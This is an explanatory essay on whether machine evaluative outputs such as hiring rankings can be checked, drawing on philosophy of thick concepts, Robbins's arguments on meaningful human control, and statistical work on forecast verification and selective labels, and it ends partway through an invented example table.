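# Checking machine evaluative judgements, and what meaningful human control requires

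## Evaluative outputs and what it means to check one

An evaluative output is a machine output that rates something as good, bad, suitable or deserving, or that picks one option as the best. Software that produces these outputs ranks job applicants, grades essays, scores loan applicants and informs judges' sentencing decisions. AI developers also often use one language model to grade another's answers.

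Someone who doubts a calculator's answer can redo the sum, but it is much less clear how to check a machine's ranking of job applicants. Researchers disagree about whether anybody can establish that a particular ranking was correct. If nobody can, it is hard to see what a vendor means by calling the software accurate. Some philosophers and lawmakers would leave such decisions to people, and a common reply is that a human recruiter's verdict is no easier to check than a machine's. Much of this argument concerns meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. It means control substantial enough that people, rather than the machine, direct the decisions and answer for them.

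### Descriptive, predictive and evaluative outputs

In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) distinguishes descriptive outputs from evaluative ones. He imagines a program that labels a photograph. Labels such as "man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptive because they state facts without passing judgement on them. If the program also labels the man "dangerous", "suspicious" or "bad", those labels are evaluative.

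Robbins has no separate class for outputs about the future, but hiring software produces many of them, so this report adds one. A predictive output concerns an event that has not happened yet, such as whether a person will still be in the job in a year. Some outputs are both evaluative and predictive. For example, calling a man dangerous partly judges him and partly predicts that he will hurt somebody.

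Suppose an employer has one post to fill, for a shift supervisor in a warehouse, and ten people apply. The employer buys a tool that reads the applications and prints a page about each person. The page for applicant 4 has these entries:

| Output for applicant 4 | Type | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a forklift licence | Descriptive | The licence |
| 80% likely to be employed here in a year | Predictive | A year's wait, and many other forecasts like it |
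| Reliable | Evaluative (thick) | Her attendance record, and a view on how much lateness a reliable person is allowed |
| Strong candidate | Evaluative (thin) | A standard of strength for this post |
| Ranked 1st of 10 | Evaluative (thin) | A standard of goodness, applied to all ten people |

All five entries look alike on the page, and a busy manager may well read them as five facts of the same kind.

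The ranking needs particular care because a tool can produce it in more than one way. The software may just sort the ten applicants by their predicted chance of staying a year. An employer can read that list as ten predictions about who will stay, but one who reads it as "best, in order" has an evaluation, and has also accepted, perhaps without noticing, that staying a year is what makes a good shift supervisor. Someone, possibly the vendor, chose to equate the two, and the printed page may not show that choice.

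### Thick and thin terms

The table's labels "thick" and "thin" come from moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces them to Bernard Williams's 1985 book *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. Thin terms, such as "good", "bad" and "wrong", express a judgement but describe very little. Thick terms, such as "selfish", "cruel" and "courageous", combine judgement with description. Not every bad act is selfish, because a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others to some degree.

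"Suspicious" is thick in this sense. According to Robbins, a person who uses the word might be describing someone who is alone, wearing a ski mask, loitering and biting their fingernails, and also judges this to be bad. Robbins illustrates the consequences of this judgement with a white neighbourhood whose residents keep calling the police about a "suspicious" person. He will probably have to deal with the police, and he also learns that people who look like him are unwelcome there. If the residents' only reason was that he is black, they have harmed him without justification and should answer for it.

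Robbins therefore wants the machine to output only "solitary" and "loitering", which someone can verify if necessary, and a human to decide whether these make the person "suspicious". But "loitering" already suggests that the person has no good reason to be there, so "standing by the door for twenty minutes" would be a safer example. The difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have found no neutral way to distinguish descriptive from evaluative terms, and that it may be vague which kind of term a word like "honest" is.

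How far one can check a thick output depends on whether its descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that the facts alone sometimes settle whether an evaluative word applies. Anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, she argued, cannot consistently deny that it is rude. If "suspicious" worked that way, a checker would only have to confirm the facts. Foot's critics reply with words that express values many people reject. A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display, refuse to condemn it, and so refuse to call it lewd in the usual disapproving sense. By the same reasoning, a resident could accept every fact about the man in the street and still see nothing suspicious in him. Foot could answer that a word may still apply even if someone refuses to use it, and the encyclopedia leaves the dispute open.

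John McDowell's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to write a checklist. He thinks an outsider who doesn't grasp why people who use a thick term approve or disapprove cannot learn to apply it correctly, and would go wrong as soon as new cases came up. A neutral description that covered exactly the same cases would let the outsider apply the term correctly anyway, so on his view there is no such description. If he is right, no fixed list of labels such as "solitary" picks out all and only the suspicious people, and whoever checks the output has to understand the outlook behind the word "suspicious".

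Hiring tools often use words of an intermediate kind. The encyclopedia discusses "This is a good knife", where "good" applies in a particular respect, and notes that philosophers dispute whether such phrases work like ordinary thick terms. "Best applicant for shift supervisor" is similar. Because the phrase is tied to the post, nobody has to settle whether applicant 4 is a good person. But it leaves open, for example, whether speed should count for more than patience with new staff. Two competent recruiters could agree on every fact about all ten applicants and still rank them differently.

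### What a check consists of

Descriptive outputs are easier to check than evaluative ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, Robbins (2021) gives the example of a program that searches X-ray scans of baggage for weapons. If it flags a bag, an officer can open it and look. The officer does not need to know how the program arrived at its output, so this check works even on an opaque system. Robbins makes a similar point about a program that picks out groups of armed people in images, since a person can look at the image and see whether they are armed.

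Robbins also discusses a program that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. The program can correctly raise the alarm, raise a false alarm, correctly stay silent, or miss a cardiac arrest. Once the crew has reached the patient, someone can tell which of these happened. Because the program's task is so clearly defined, people can test how well it performs. Robbins thinks that using a system outside testing without knowing how well it performs is as unethical as using one that seldom succeeds.

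Checking a predictive output means waiting for the outcome. If the tool's page shows "will still be employed here in a year", the employer waits a year and looks at the payroll. This works for applicant 4 if the employer hires her. The other nine never get the chance to stay or leave, so the predictions about them cannot be checked this way. Acting on a prediction can also make it harder to check. Robbins imagines a program that searches social media for the people most at risk of radicalisation, and he considers it next to impossible to show empirically that it makes fewer false accusations than human analysts. Part of the difficulty is that if the authorities step in and the person never turns to violence, the intervention may have worked, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

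Checking an evaluative output requires a standard of goodness that is independent of the verdict, because the checker cannot inspect an object or wait for an event to find out whether the verdict is right. If a tool ranks applicant 4 as the best of ten, the standard must determine whether that is true regardless of what the tool printed. Running the tool again does not supply such a standard, and neither does the agreement of a hiring panel that has already seen the ranking. People dispute whether a suitable standard exists for outputs like this, and Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025) that nobody can measure how effective a machine with evaluative outputs is.

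### Single cases and averages

So far, "checking" has meant individual-case verification, which establishes whether a particular output was correct. Vendors and researchers usually report system-level validation instead. This establishes how well a system does on average over many cases, by a stated measure. One can be done without the other, as in weather forecasting.

Take plain yes/no forecasts first. The guide to forecast verification published by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, works through an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

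| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| No rain forecast | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Both kinds of check are possible here. Anyone can look up a given day and see whether that day's forecast was right, and adding up the 365 daily results gives the totals. The forecaster was right on 82 + 222 = 304 days, or 83% of the time.

A single day's outcome can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. *Consideration of Probability*, a guidance page from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that a 40% chance that an event will occur is also a 60% chance that it will not. A forecast of a 40% chance of rain is therefore consistent with either a wet day or a dry one.

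Many days of forecasts, though, can show that a forecaster is unreliable. If the 40% forecasts are reliable, it should rain on about 40% of the days that received one; if it rained on 70% of them, the forecasts were too low. Meteorologists plot forecast probability against observed frequency in a reliability diagram, which covers every level of probability. In an example from ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, rain forecast with 100% probability arrives on only 80% of occasions, which is over-forecasting. Such errors are common, and forecasters can correct for them statistically, which they call calibration. A weather service can therefore show that its probabilities are reliable on average, although nobody can prove any single one right.

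The 80% on applicant 4's page works the same way. If she resigns after three months, the tool may still be well calibrated. To find out, the vendor would have to look at several hundred people who had received an 80% and been hired, and check whether about four in five stayed the year.

An average is also a limited guide to any single case. The rain forecaster's 83% does not show which days belong to the other 17%. An average over one population also may not hold for another. CAWCR warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions in the sample, so it recommends splitting the cases by season or region. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) similarly argues that benchmarks and audits of AI products cannot give assurance about performance in other domains or for other groups of users. A hiring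 tool that did well on office staff in one country might do badly on warehouse supervisors in another.

A weather service can check its probability forecasts, including the 40% ones, by comparing them with whether it rained. An employer who wants to validate a ranking of applicants first has to decide what outcome would show that an applicant was the best choice. This is true even if the employer claims only that the tool chooses well on average, and not that any single choice is provably right.

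### Ground truth, proxies and accuracy

A system's ground truth is the set of answers that people treat as correct when they calculate its performance. For rain, these answers come from instruments, but CAWCR cautions that even these observations contain errors. Forecasters mostly ignore these errors, which is reasonable as long as the errors are much smaller than those they expect in the forecasts.

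Accuracy here means the number of correct outputs divided by the total number of outputs, such as the 304 out of 365 above. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In the same invented year, somebody who forecast "no rain" every day would have been right on 260 days, or 71% of the time, with no knowledge of the weather. The problem is worse for the warehouse post. If exactly one of the ten applicants is the best, a program that labels all ten "not the best" is 90% accurate but useless for finding that applicant.

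The larger difficulty is that someone has to decide which outputs are correct before anyone can count them. No instrument records which applicant was best, so the employer has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality of interest. It could count an applicant as good if she stayed a year, or if her supervisor rated her highly after six months. It could also use the past choices of the firm's own recruiters.

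Each of these proxies has an obvious weakness in construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is said to measure. Some people stay in a job because they can't find another. A supervisor may rate friendliness instead of competence, or may have seen the tool's ranking beforehand, in which case the rating is no longer independent of the ranking. If the proxy is the recruiters' past choices, "accuracy" becomes the rate at which the tool agrees with those recruiters. If they favoured men, the tool will score higher by favouring men as well. Robbins's examples of harm include a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped after it showed bias against women.

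If a rain forecast is 83% accurate, the forecasts matched the observations on 83% of days. If a tool that selects the best applicant is 83% accurate, its outputs matched the chosen proxy in 83% of cases. The calculation takes the proxy as given, so the figure does not measure whether the proxy was a good one. The same tool, ranking the same ten applicants in the same order, could score well when checked against retention and badly when checked against supervisors' ratings.

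## The conceptual argument that evaluative outputs cannot be checked

Robbins thinks evaluative machines have a more fundamental problem than a badly chosen proxy. In *What machines shouldn't do*, he concludes that people should not give machines evaluative work at all. He reached this view through an earlier complaint about explanations, which still shapes his argument.

### From explanations to evaluations

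In the late 2010s many organisations called for AI systems whose decisions people could understand. In his thesis, Robbins collects such calls from Google, Microsoft's chief executive and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He takes their shared purpose to be human control. Someone who knows why a system produced an output can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it.

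If that is the purpose, the explanation has to go to the person using the system. Suppose a program rejects a loan application and reports that the applicant's debts are high relative to her income. The applicant may find this interesting, but only someone who knows lending can tell whether the ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. The explanation also has to give reasons. When a girl hits her brother, her parents want to know that he took her favourite toy, because that might count for or against what she did. A description of how her arm moved is no use to them.

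Robbins denies that a good track record can replace such reasons. He imagines a sniper who has never killed a civilian and then shoots a young child. Her superior asks why she did it, and someone answers that it must have been right, since she had never killed a civilian before. Nobody should be satisfied with that answer, because system-level validation, however good, does not justify an individual act.

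Robbins objects to explainable AI on the grounds that a person can check a machine's reasons only if they already know what a good reason for that output would be. But anyone who knows that, he argues, doesn't need machine learning, because an ordinary program could apply the known conditions. His example is an autonomous weapon that gives reasons for killing a suspect. If the people in charge already know which reasons suffice, they can use a simpler weapon and follow a procedure they approved beforehand.

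This argument overlooks that people often recognise a good reason they could not have listed in advance. A recruiter who reads that applicant 4 spent two winters running night deliveries for a food bank can see at once that this matters for a warehouse supervisor, although no checklist would have mentioned it. A program that found that line in several hundred pages would be useful, and the recruiter could still check whether the reason was good. McDowell's view of thick terms also counts against the dilemma, since on that view people who use "suspicious" competently have no complete rule to give a programmer. A weaker point does hold, which is that an explanation only helps someone who already has some grasp of the standard.

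Robbins concluded that machines should not produce outputs that require explanations. At the end of his thesis, he conjectures that these are evaluative outputs with morally significant consequences, such as a decision to detain or shoot a suspected terrorist. A chess program's moves need no explanation in this sense, because a bad move has no consequence beyond losing the game.

In a 2021 interview with Delta, a magazine of Delft University of Technology, he drops the restriction to significant consequences and rules out aesthetic decisions as well, arguing that nobody can judge how effective a machine is at making them. This argument applies even to a program that picks the prettiest holiday photograph, which can hardly hurt anyone, because nobody can say how well the program works if its choices can't be checked.

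### The premises

By 2023 Robbins was using both tests together. In the abstract of a talk that was also called *What machines shouldn’t do*, he would allow machines only those decisions that need no justifying explanation and whose efficacy someone could in principle prove. The abstract of the 2025 article again contains both ideas, alongside two ethical arguments about moral agency and human values. Joined into one argument, the two ideas about checking can be reconstructed like this:

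1. Nobody should use a machine, outside testing, unless someone can establish how effective it is.
2. To establish that, someone must be able to tell which of its outputs were correct.
3. There are two ways to tell: compare the output with something independent of it, or examine the considerations that led to it.
4. For an evaluative output, there is nothing independent to compare it with.
5. Current AI systems do not provide the considerations that led to their outputs.
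6. So nobody can tell which of a machine's evaluative outputs were correct, or how effective the machine is.
7. So nobody should use machines for evaluative outputs.

Robbins gives his plainest case for premise 4 in the Delta interview. A camera system could flag a man for loitering, defined as staying within the same two metres for more than two minutes. Anyone with the recording and a watch could then check whether the system was right. If another system labels the same man suspicious, no measurement of distance or time settles whether he is. Robbins infers that we can never tell anything about that system's efficacy.

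"Anything" is too strong, since Robbins says in the same interview that people might find out whether the system flags more people because of their skin colour, as they have with other systems. Suppose testers show it two recordings that differ only in the man's skin colour, and it labels only one man suspicious. At least one of those outputs is wrong, since skin colour is no reason for suspicion. The testers have found a fault without knowing which output is wrong, though they still don't know how often the system is right.

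Only premise 5 distinguishes machines from people. Without it, the argument would apply just as well to a recruiter who reads ten applications and names her favourite, because we have no more to compare her verdict with than we have for the tool's. The case against machines in particular therefore depends on what reasons they can give.

### Reasons written by a language model

Premise 5 fits an image classifier that outputs only a label. A language model asked to rank the ten applicants can also write a paragraph of reasons about each of them, and many of these paragraphs will look like a recruiter could have written them. Whether this makes the premise false for language models depends on what "considerations" means.

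A verdict may only need good reasons in its favour, whoever finds them. If so, the model's paragraph can help. The recruiter reads that applicant 4 has led a night shift and holds a forklift licence, confirms both, and decides whether they make the applicant a strong candidate. But by then the recruiter has evaluated the applicant herself. To endorse "1st of 10", she would also have to go through the other nine applications, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

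In the abstract of *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins refers to the considerations "used to reach" a judgement, which suggests a stricter requirement. The residents who call the police about a black man in their street might tell the officer that he was walking slowly. If they would have ignored a white man walking at the same pace, the black man's pace was an excuse, and their call was unjustified even if walking slowly is sometimes a fair reason for concern.

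By this stricter requirement, the model's paragraph counts only if it reports what produced the ranking. A tester can look for mismatches by changing only the applicant's name. If applicant 4 then falls from first to sixth, and the new paragraph cites her lack of experience, the stated reason is not what caused the drop. Passing this test proves less, because the tester can rule out only the influences she thought to vary. The requirement is also hard for human recruiters, who can give false reasons, sometimes sincerely.

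Requiring whoever gives a reason to be answerable for it would not stop anyone from using the model's paragraph to check whether the verdict was sound. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics who have considered the matter place responsibility for a machine's actions on a human being in every case. If those critics are right, the model's paragraph becomes somebody's reason only when a person adopts it, which affects who answers for the verdict.

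So premise 5, as stated, is no longer true of every system. A safer version is that current systems often give reasons without any assurance that those reasons produced the output.

### Good for a purpose

Premise 4 also has problems, starting with the word "good". A good knife cuts well, and anyone can test that by cutting something. Textbooks on human resource management treat hiring in a similar way. According to *Hiring algorithms and choice*, the traditional view is that employers hold interviews to predict how a candidate will perform and how well they will fit the organisation's requirements, values and culture. If "best applicant" means "the one who will perform best", a ranking is a list of predictions that an employer can test against results.

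One of Robbins's own examples, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, works this way. AlphaGo plays the board game Go by choosing the move it rates as best. That is an evaluative output by the definition used here, yet Robbins lists AlphaGo among the machines whose effectiveness people can measure. They measure it by letting it play. The purpose of a move is to win the game, and the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to prove that any single move was the best available.

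The best reply is that no rule book sets out what a warehouse supervisor is for. She might be good at keeping output high, at keeping staff or at preventing accidents, and a different applicant could come first on each measure. "Fit with our values and culture" is no help, because judging fit is another evaluation. Criminal sentencing has the same problem, with more at stake. Some theorists want the sentence that most reduces crime, and others want the one the offender deserves, so a program that does well by the first standard may do badly by the second.

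Robbins could also answer that once an employer settles on one measurable purpose, the output becomes predictive, and his argument never concerned predictions. This is fair, but if every evaluation with an agreed measure stops counting as an evaluation, premise 4 becomes true by definition, and an employer can no longer learn anything from it about tools with an agreed measure. The premise still matters where people have not agreed on a purpose or cannot measure the one they share.

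### Splitting the verdict into parts

Another way to resist premise 4 is to divide the verdict. Suppose the warehouse cares only about how fast each applicant worked in their last job and how many of the new starters they trained went on to finish the training. Previous employers have records of both, which the warehouse converts into marks out of ten.

| | Speed | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant 4 | 9 | 5 |
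| Applicant 7 | 6 | 9 |

Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to speed, so that training gets 1 − *w*. The totals are:

- Applicant 4: 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*
- Applicant 7: 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 3*w*

Applicants 4 and 7 tie when *w* is 4/7, or about 57%. Applicant 4 wins if speed counts for more than that, and applicant 7 wins if it counts for less. Anyone can check the records and the arithmetic. The remaining disagreement is about *w* (and about how many extra pallets an hour are worth one mark), which is much narrower than a disagreement about who is best.

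This is close to what Robbins recommends, which is to leave the descriptive labels to the machine and the verdict to a person. Splitting a verdict therefore does little to defend machine evaluation. If the employer chooses the weights, the program only does the arithmetic. A learning system that derives the weights from past hiring decisions has taken over the evaluative part, and previous employers' records cannot show that its weights are right.

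The overall judgement may also not be a simple sum of its parts. Speed counts in an applicant's favour unless she gets it by skipping safety checks, so its weight depends on other facts about her. The employer can add that exception, but there will be others, and if McDowell is right, no list of them will ever be complete.

Robbins's recommendation to restrict machines to descriptive labels also has a gap, because deciding which facts to report is partly an evaluation. A program could report that a man is alone and has been standing still for ten minutes, and omit that he is at a bus stop. The report would be descriptive and true, but it would mislead the guard who reads it. The restriction therefore reduces the machine's influence on the verdict without removing it.

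The splitting can be hard in practice, as it is in counter-terrorism software. A developer who wants to detect terrorists needs an operational definition, a rule precise enough for different people to label the same examples the same way. In *Construct Validity in Automated Counterterrorism Analysis*, the philosopher Adrian Yee argues that the definitions of "terrorist" used in AI are hard to justify, partly because they lack construct validity.

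Defining a terrorist as "someone who uses violence against civilians for political ends" leaves out a person who bombs an army barracks, and arguably includes some governments. A drafter can add clauses for these cases. But calling someone a terrorist condemns them, so people who disagree about whether to condemn an armed movement will also disagree about the clauses.

Machine learning lets a developer use training examples instead of writing a definition. Robbins describes an agency that adopts a program trained on the phone activity of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and he warns the agency to be careful before using it on far-right groups. Such a program detects something like "uses a phone as members of those two organisations did". It could score very well on test data from the same two organisations even if that is not a sensible way to define a terrorist.

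Yee would allow machine learning at most for identifying particular individuals whom the authorities already deem terrorists. He opposes using it to find possible terrorists in a wider group or to predict attacks. The use he would allow is largely descriptive. Border systems of the kind Robbins mentions compare a traveller's face with a database of known or suspected terrorists, and an officer can check a match against the traveller's documents. People made an evaluative judgement earlier, when they decided that the person belonged in the database, and the match does not test that judgement.

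### Evaluative facts

Moral realists hold that there are evaluative facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, and if such facts extend to matters like hiring, "applicant 4 is the best of the ten" could be true or false even though nobody can find out which. The tool would then have a real accuracy that nobody knows.

Robbins can accept all of this, because premise 4 is about what a checker can compare the verdict with, and that cannot be a fact that nobody can find out.

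A realist can do better by pointing out that some evaluative facts are easy to know. An applicant who lost two jobs for fighting and has never supervised anyone is a worse choice for this post than one with ten good years in the same role. Testers could collect several hundred pairs as clear as this one, agree on the answers before running the tool, and count how often it gets them right. This would be the kind of independent comparison that premise 4 rules out. It would also be useful, since nobody should trust a tool with hard cases if it fails the easy ones.

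The test cannot show that the tool is good at hard cases. CAWCR's warning about pooling unlike cases applies here, because a high score on obvious pairs may hide poor performance on close ones. The test may be enough for an employer who only wants to screen out clearly unsuitable people, but an employer who wants the tool to choose between two good finalists still needs evidence of how it performs on close pairs.

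### Incommensurable options and parity

There may be no fact about which of two good finalists is better. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common scale measures both. Speed and patience with new staff might be incommensurable. If they are, the marks out of ten impose a common scale that does not exist.

Suppose a careful employer knows everything relevant about applicants 4 and 7 and judges that neither is better. A small change suggests that they are not equal either. Applicant 4 earns a first-aid certificate, which makes her a slightly better candidate than she was before. If the two had been exactly equal, the certificate would now put her ahead. Many people would say that it does not, and that the choice is as hard as ever. If they are right, applicant 4 was neither better nor worse than applicant 7, and the two were not equally good either.

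One explanation is that nobody can compare them at all. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang offers another, that the two are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for things to compare. She argues that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. She then imagines a line of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Chang thinks that if Mozart is comparable with one painter in the line, a slight improvement cannot make the next one incomparable with him. If she is right, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, although he seems to be neither more creative, less creative, nor equally creative.

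Not everyone accepts the fourth relation. Arguments that proceed by many small steps are notoriously risky. Removing one grain from a heap never seems to destroy it, yet removing enough of them does. The philosopher John Broome explains hard comparisons by vagueness. On his account, "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, and in a hard case it is indeterminate whether one option is better.

Either account makes a ranking difficult to check. If applicants 4 and 7 are on a par and both are better than the other eight, then no applicant is better than all the rest, and "ranked 1st", if it means better than all the rest, is false of every applicant. If Broome is right, the statement that an applicant is ranked 1st may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. More information about the applicants would not help in either case.

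A checker could still ask whether the tool passed over anyone better. Choosing either applicant 4 or applicant 7 passes that test. The weighted formula hides this because it produces a single winner for every value of *w* except 4/7. A tool that could print "4 or 7" would inform the employer more accurately, but that output could not count as a success if the tool were scored on how often it finds "the best applicant".

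### How people identify good human judges

People find others whose judgement they trust, and it is reasonable to ask whether they could assess a machine in the same way. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about moral experts, and they are not very optimistic about people's ability to identify them.

Michael Cholbi sets out what he calls the credentials problem in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). Someone who needs moral advice is poorly placed to tell who gives good advice, because that requires knowing which advice is correct, and anyone who knows that doesn't need an expert. The reasoning closely resembles Robbins's objection to explainable AI, except that Cholbi's adviser is human.

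Sarah McGrath, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), emphasises that there is no independent check on answers to disputed moral questions. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, but people have to assess an adviser's answers to such questions with their own moral judgement. Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* draws a related contrast between moral advice, which tells people what to do, and a financial adviser's estimate of how much one loan would save over another, which clients take on trust.

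Hiring is only partly a moral matter, so the credentials problem applies to it only in part. If a recruiter's past choices have mostly turned out well by measures that her employer accepts, she has a track record, and a tool can acquire one in the same way. Where no such results exist, colleagues can question her about invented cases to see whether she changes her mind when a relevant fact changes and ignores changes that are irrelevant. Testers can do the same with a language model, and far more often than they could with a recruiter.

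They can also ask for second opinions. If five recruiters read the applications separately and all prefer applicant 4, that is some evidence in her favour, provided they don't all share the same prejudice. Five recruiters who learned the job from the same manager would be a weak panel, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Machine opinions are easy to multiply, but *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns that machine evaluators whose errors are correlated may add much less evidence than one would expect from their number. It recommends using different methods, sources of evidence or human expertise rather than more copies of similar evaluators.

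None of these checks proves that a particular verdict was correct, but they give people some grounds for trusting one judge more than another, which counts against premise 4 in its unrestricted form. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes that people accept an AI's recommendations by default only where it has demonstrated its reliability, and that a person step in when the evidence conflicts or the system operates outside its domain. If nobody could ever show that an evaluator was reliable, no evaluative output would meet that condition. But no human evaluator would meet it either, and a principle is too strong if it implies that nobody can sensibly rely on a teacher's opinion of an essay or a mechanic's opinion of a used car.

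### The version that survives

The argument holds if its fourth premise is narrowed to say that there is nothing independent to compare an evaluative output with *unless people accepted a standard before seeing the output*. AlphaGo meets that condition because the rules of Go provide the standard. A hiring tool meets it to the extent that the employer has said what counts as a good hire and can measure it. A set of obvious pairs meets it only for obvious cases. A tool meant to find the best of several strong applicants without a stated standard does not meet it. Nobody can establish how accurate that tool is, and if the leading applicants are on a par, the one it picks is not the best.

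Under the narrower premise, an employer can demand that a vendor name the standard and show how the tool performs against it. People would still have to argue separately about whether the standard is good.

The argument in this form also does not favour people over machines. A recruiter with no stated standard is as hard to check as the tool. To prefer the recruiter, Robbins must also claim that she, unlike the tool, can disclose the considerations that actually led to a judgement. Whether that is true depends partly on facts about recruiters and particular systems, which conceptual argument alone cannot establish.

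## What can be calculated when the right answer is unknown

An employer can set a standard for a hiring tool in advance and still not know how often the tool meets it, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and may have only a proxy for how well its hires perform. When no outcome shows whether the tool was right, testers have to compare its judgement with people's opinions or with its other judgements. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how much each comparison can show.

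### Rejected applicants and worst-case bounds

Suppose a retail chain has 1,000 applicants for warehouse jobs. It counts a hire as a success if the person stays a year and meets an agreed standard of work. Its tool advances 200 people, the chain hires them all, and 140 succeed. The tool's precision is the share of the people it advanced who succeeded, which is 140/200, or 70%.

Accuracy also counts rejections, and a rejection is correct if the person would have failed. The chain never employed the other 800, so it doesn't know how many of them would have. If *s* is the share of the 800 who would have succeeded, then:

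accuracy = (140 + 800(1 − *s*)) / 1,000 = 0.94 − 0.8*s*

The tool is 94% accurate if all 800 would have failed and 14% accurate if all 800 would have succeeded. The chain's records are compatible with any figure in that range.

The 70% success rate does not show that the tool did better than a lottery. If 70% of the rejected applicants would also have succeeded, choosing 200 applicants at random would have done just as well on average, and if 80% would have, random choice would have done better.

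*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him, so if a program would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody can score that decision.

The range from 14% to 94% is an example of worst-case bounds. It assumes nothing about the missing cases except that each applicant would either succeed or fail if hired, regardless of who else got a job. According to Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran used such bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so wide. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to causal questions, and the bounds are now often named after him. Their width equals the share of people whose outcomes are missing. If the tool had advanced 900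 of the 1,000 applicants, the gap would be only 10 points, so users learn less about the accuracy of a more selective tool.

### Narrowing the bounds

Further assumptions or data about the 800 shrink the range. The figures below are invented, like those above:

| What the chain assumes or finds out | Success rate among the 800 | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–100% | 14–94% |
| They would succeed at most as often as the 200, and at least a quarter as often | 17.5–70% | 38–80% |
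| A generous recruiter hired 80 of 100 randomly assigned applicants, and 30 succeeded | 20–45% | 58–78% |
| The chain hires 80 of the 800 at random, and 24 succeed | about 20–40% | about 62–78% |

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, make precise the kind of assumption used in the second row. They write the success rate of all applicants with given characteristics as the rate among those selected, plus the share rejected times the gap between the two groups (the rejected group's rate minus the selected group's). For the chain as a whole, this is 0.70 + 0.80 × gap. Worst-case bounds allow every possible gap, from −0.70 to +0.30, and a researcher with reason to do so can set tighter limits.

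Rambachan and colleagues also calculate how large the gap must be before a conclusion fails, which they call a breakdown level. In loan data from an Australian bank, a credit score looked more accurate for people with higher incomes as long as the analysis ignored unrecorded differences between applicants who received loans and those who didn't. They report how large those differences would have to be for the advantage to vanish, so readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible. For the claim that the chain's tool beats a lottery, the breakdown level is a success rate of 70% among the 800.

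The third row can be calculated only if the chain happened to assign applications to recruiters at random before it bought the tool. In that case, the generous recruiter's 100 applicants resemble everyone else's. At least 30 of them were good enough, and at most 50, since she turned away only 20. If this year's applicants are similar, between 30% and 50% of all 1,000 would have succeeded, ignoring chance variation. The rest of the row is calculated from that range.

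Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges in another way, called contraction. Suppose defendants go to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of her 100 while a strict judge releases 70 of his. Testers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 20 the program rates as riskiest. They then compare the remaining 70 with the strict judge's 70. If fewer of the program's 70 fail to return, the program chose better than the strict judge. The result still depends on the lenient judge's decisions, because the method assumes the program would also have jailed the ten people she jailed.

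The fourth row gives the most direct remedy, which is to hire a random sample of the rejected applicants. Their results estimate the success rate of all the rejected applicants without any theory about why the tool rejected them. Here 80 extra hires shrink the gap from 80 points to about 16. They also show that the tool beats a lottery, since 70% of its choices succeeded against roughly 30% of the others. However, 56 of the 80 extra hires fail. The sample also has to be random, because if a manager picks the 80 who look most promising, their results can't be used to estimate how the other 720 would have done.

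A common shortcut is to assume that rejected applicants would have done as well as hired applicants with the same recorded characteristics. This is doubtful when recruiters choose, because they notice things in interviews that are never recorded. When the tool chooses by a cut-off score, nobody below the cut-off is hired, so there is nobody to compare the rejected applicants with. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) point out that standard corrections require everyone to have some chance of selection, a requirement they consider rarely reasonable when outcomes are known only for the people selected.

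### When the selected cases mislead

Testing a tool only on the people it selected can also make its scores correlate negatively with success. In a simulation described in *A ’compensatory selection’ effect with standardized tests*, an admissions test had no bearing on whether students finished their degrees, and its scores did not correlate with completion when the university admitted everybody. When the university admitted only the top 10% on a sum of four measures, test scores had a strong negative correlation with completion among admitted students, because those with poor test scores had got in by doing very well on the other measures.

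Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a similar reversal in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of acute coronary disease show up on an ECG and others may not, and doctors confirm the disease only in patients they choose to test invasively. Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow:

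| | Patients | Ill | Tested | Ill among the tested | Ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 1,000 | 50 | 78 | 40 (51%) | 10 of 922 (1%) |
| Abnormal ECG | 1,000 | 250 | 900 | 225 (25%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

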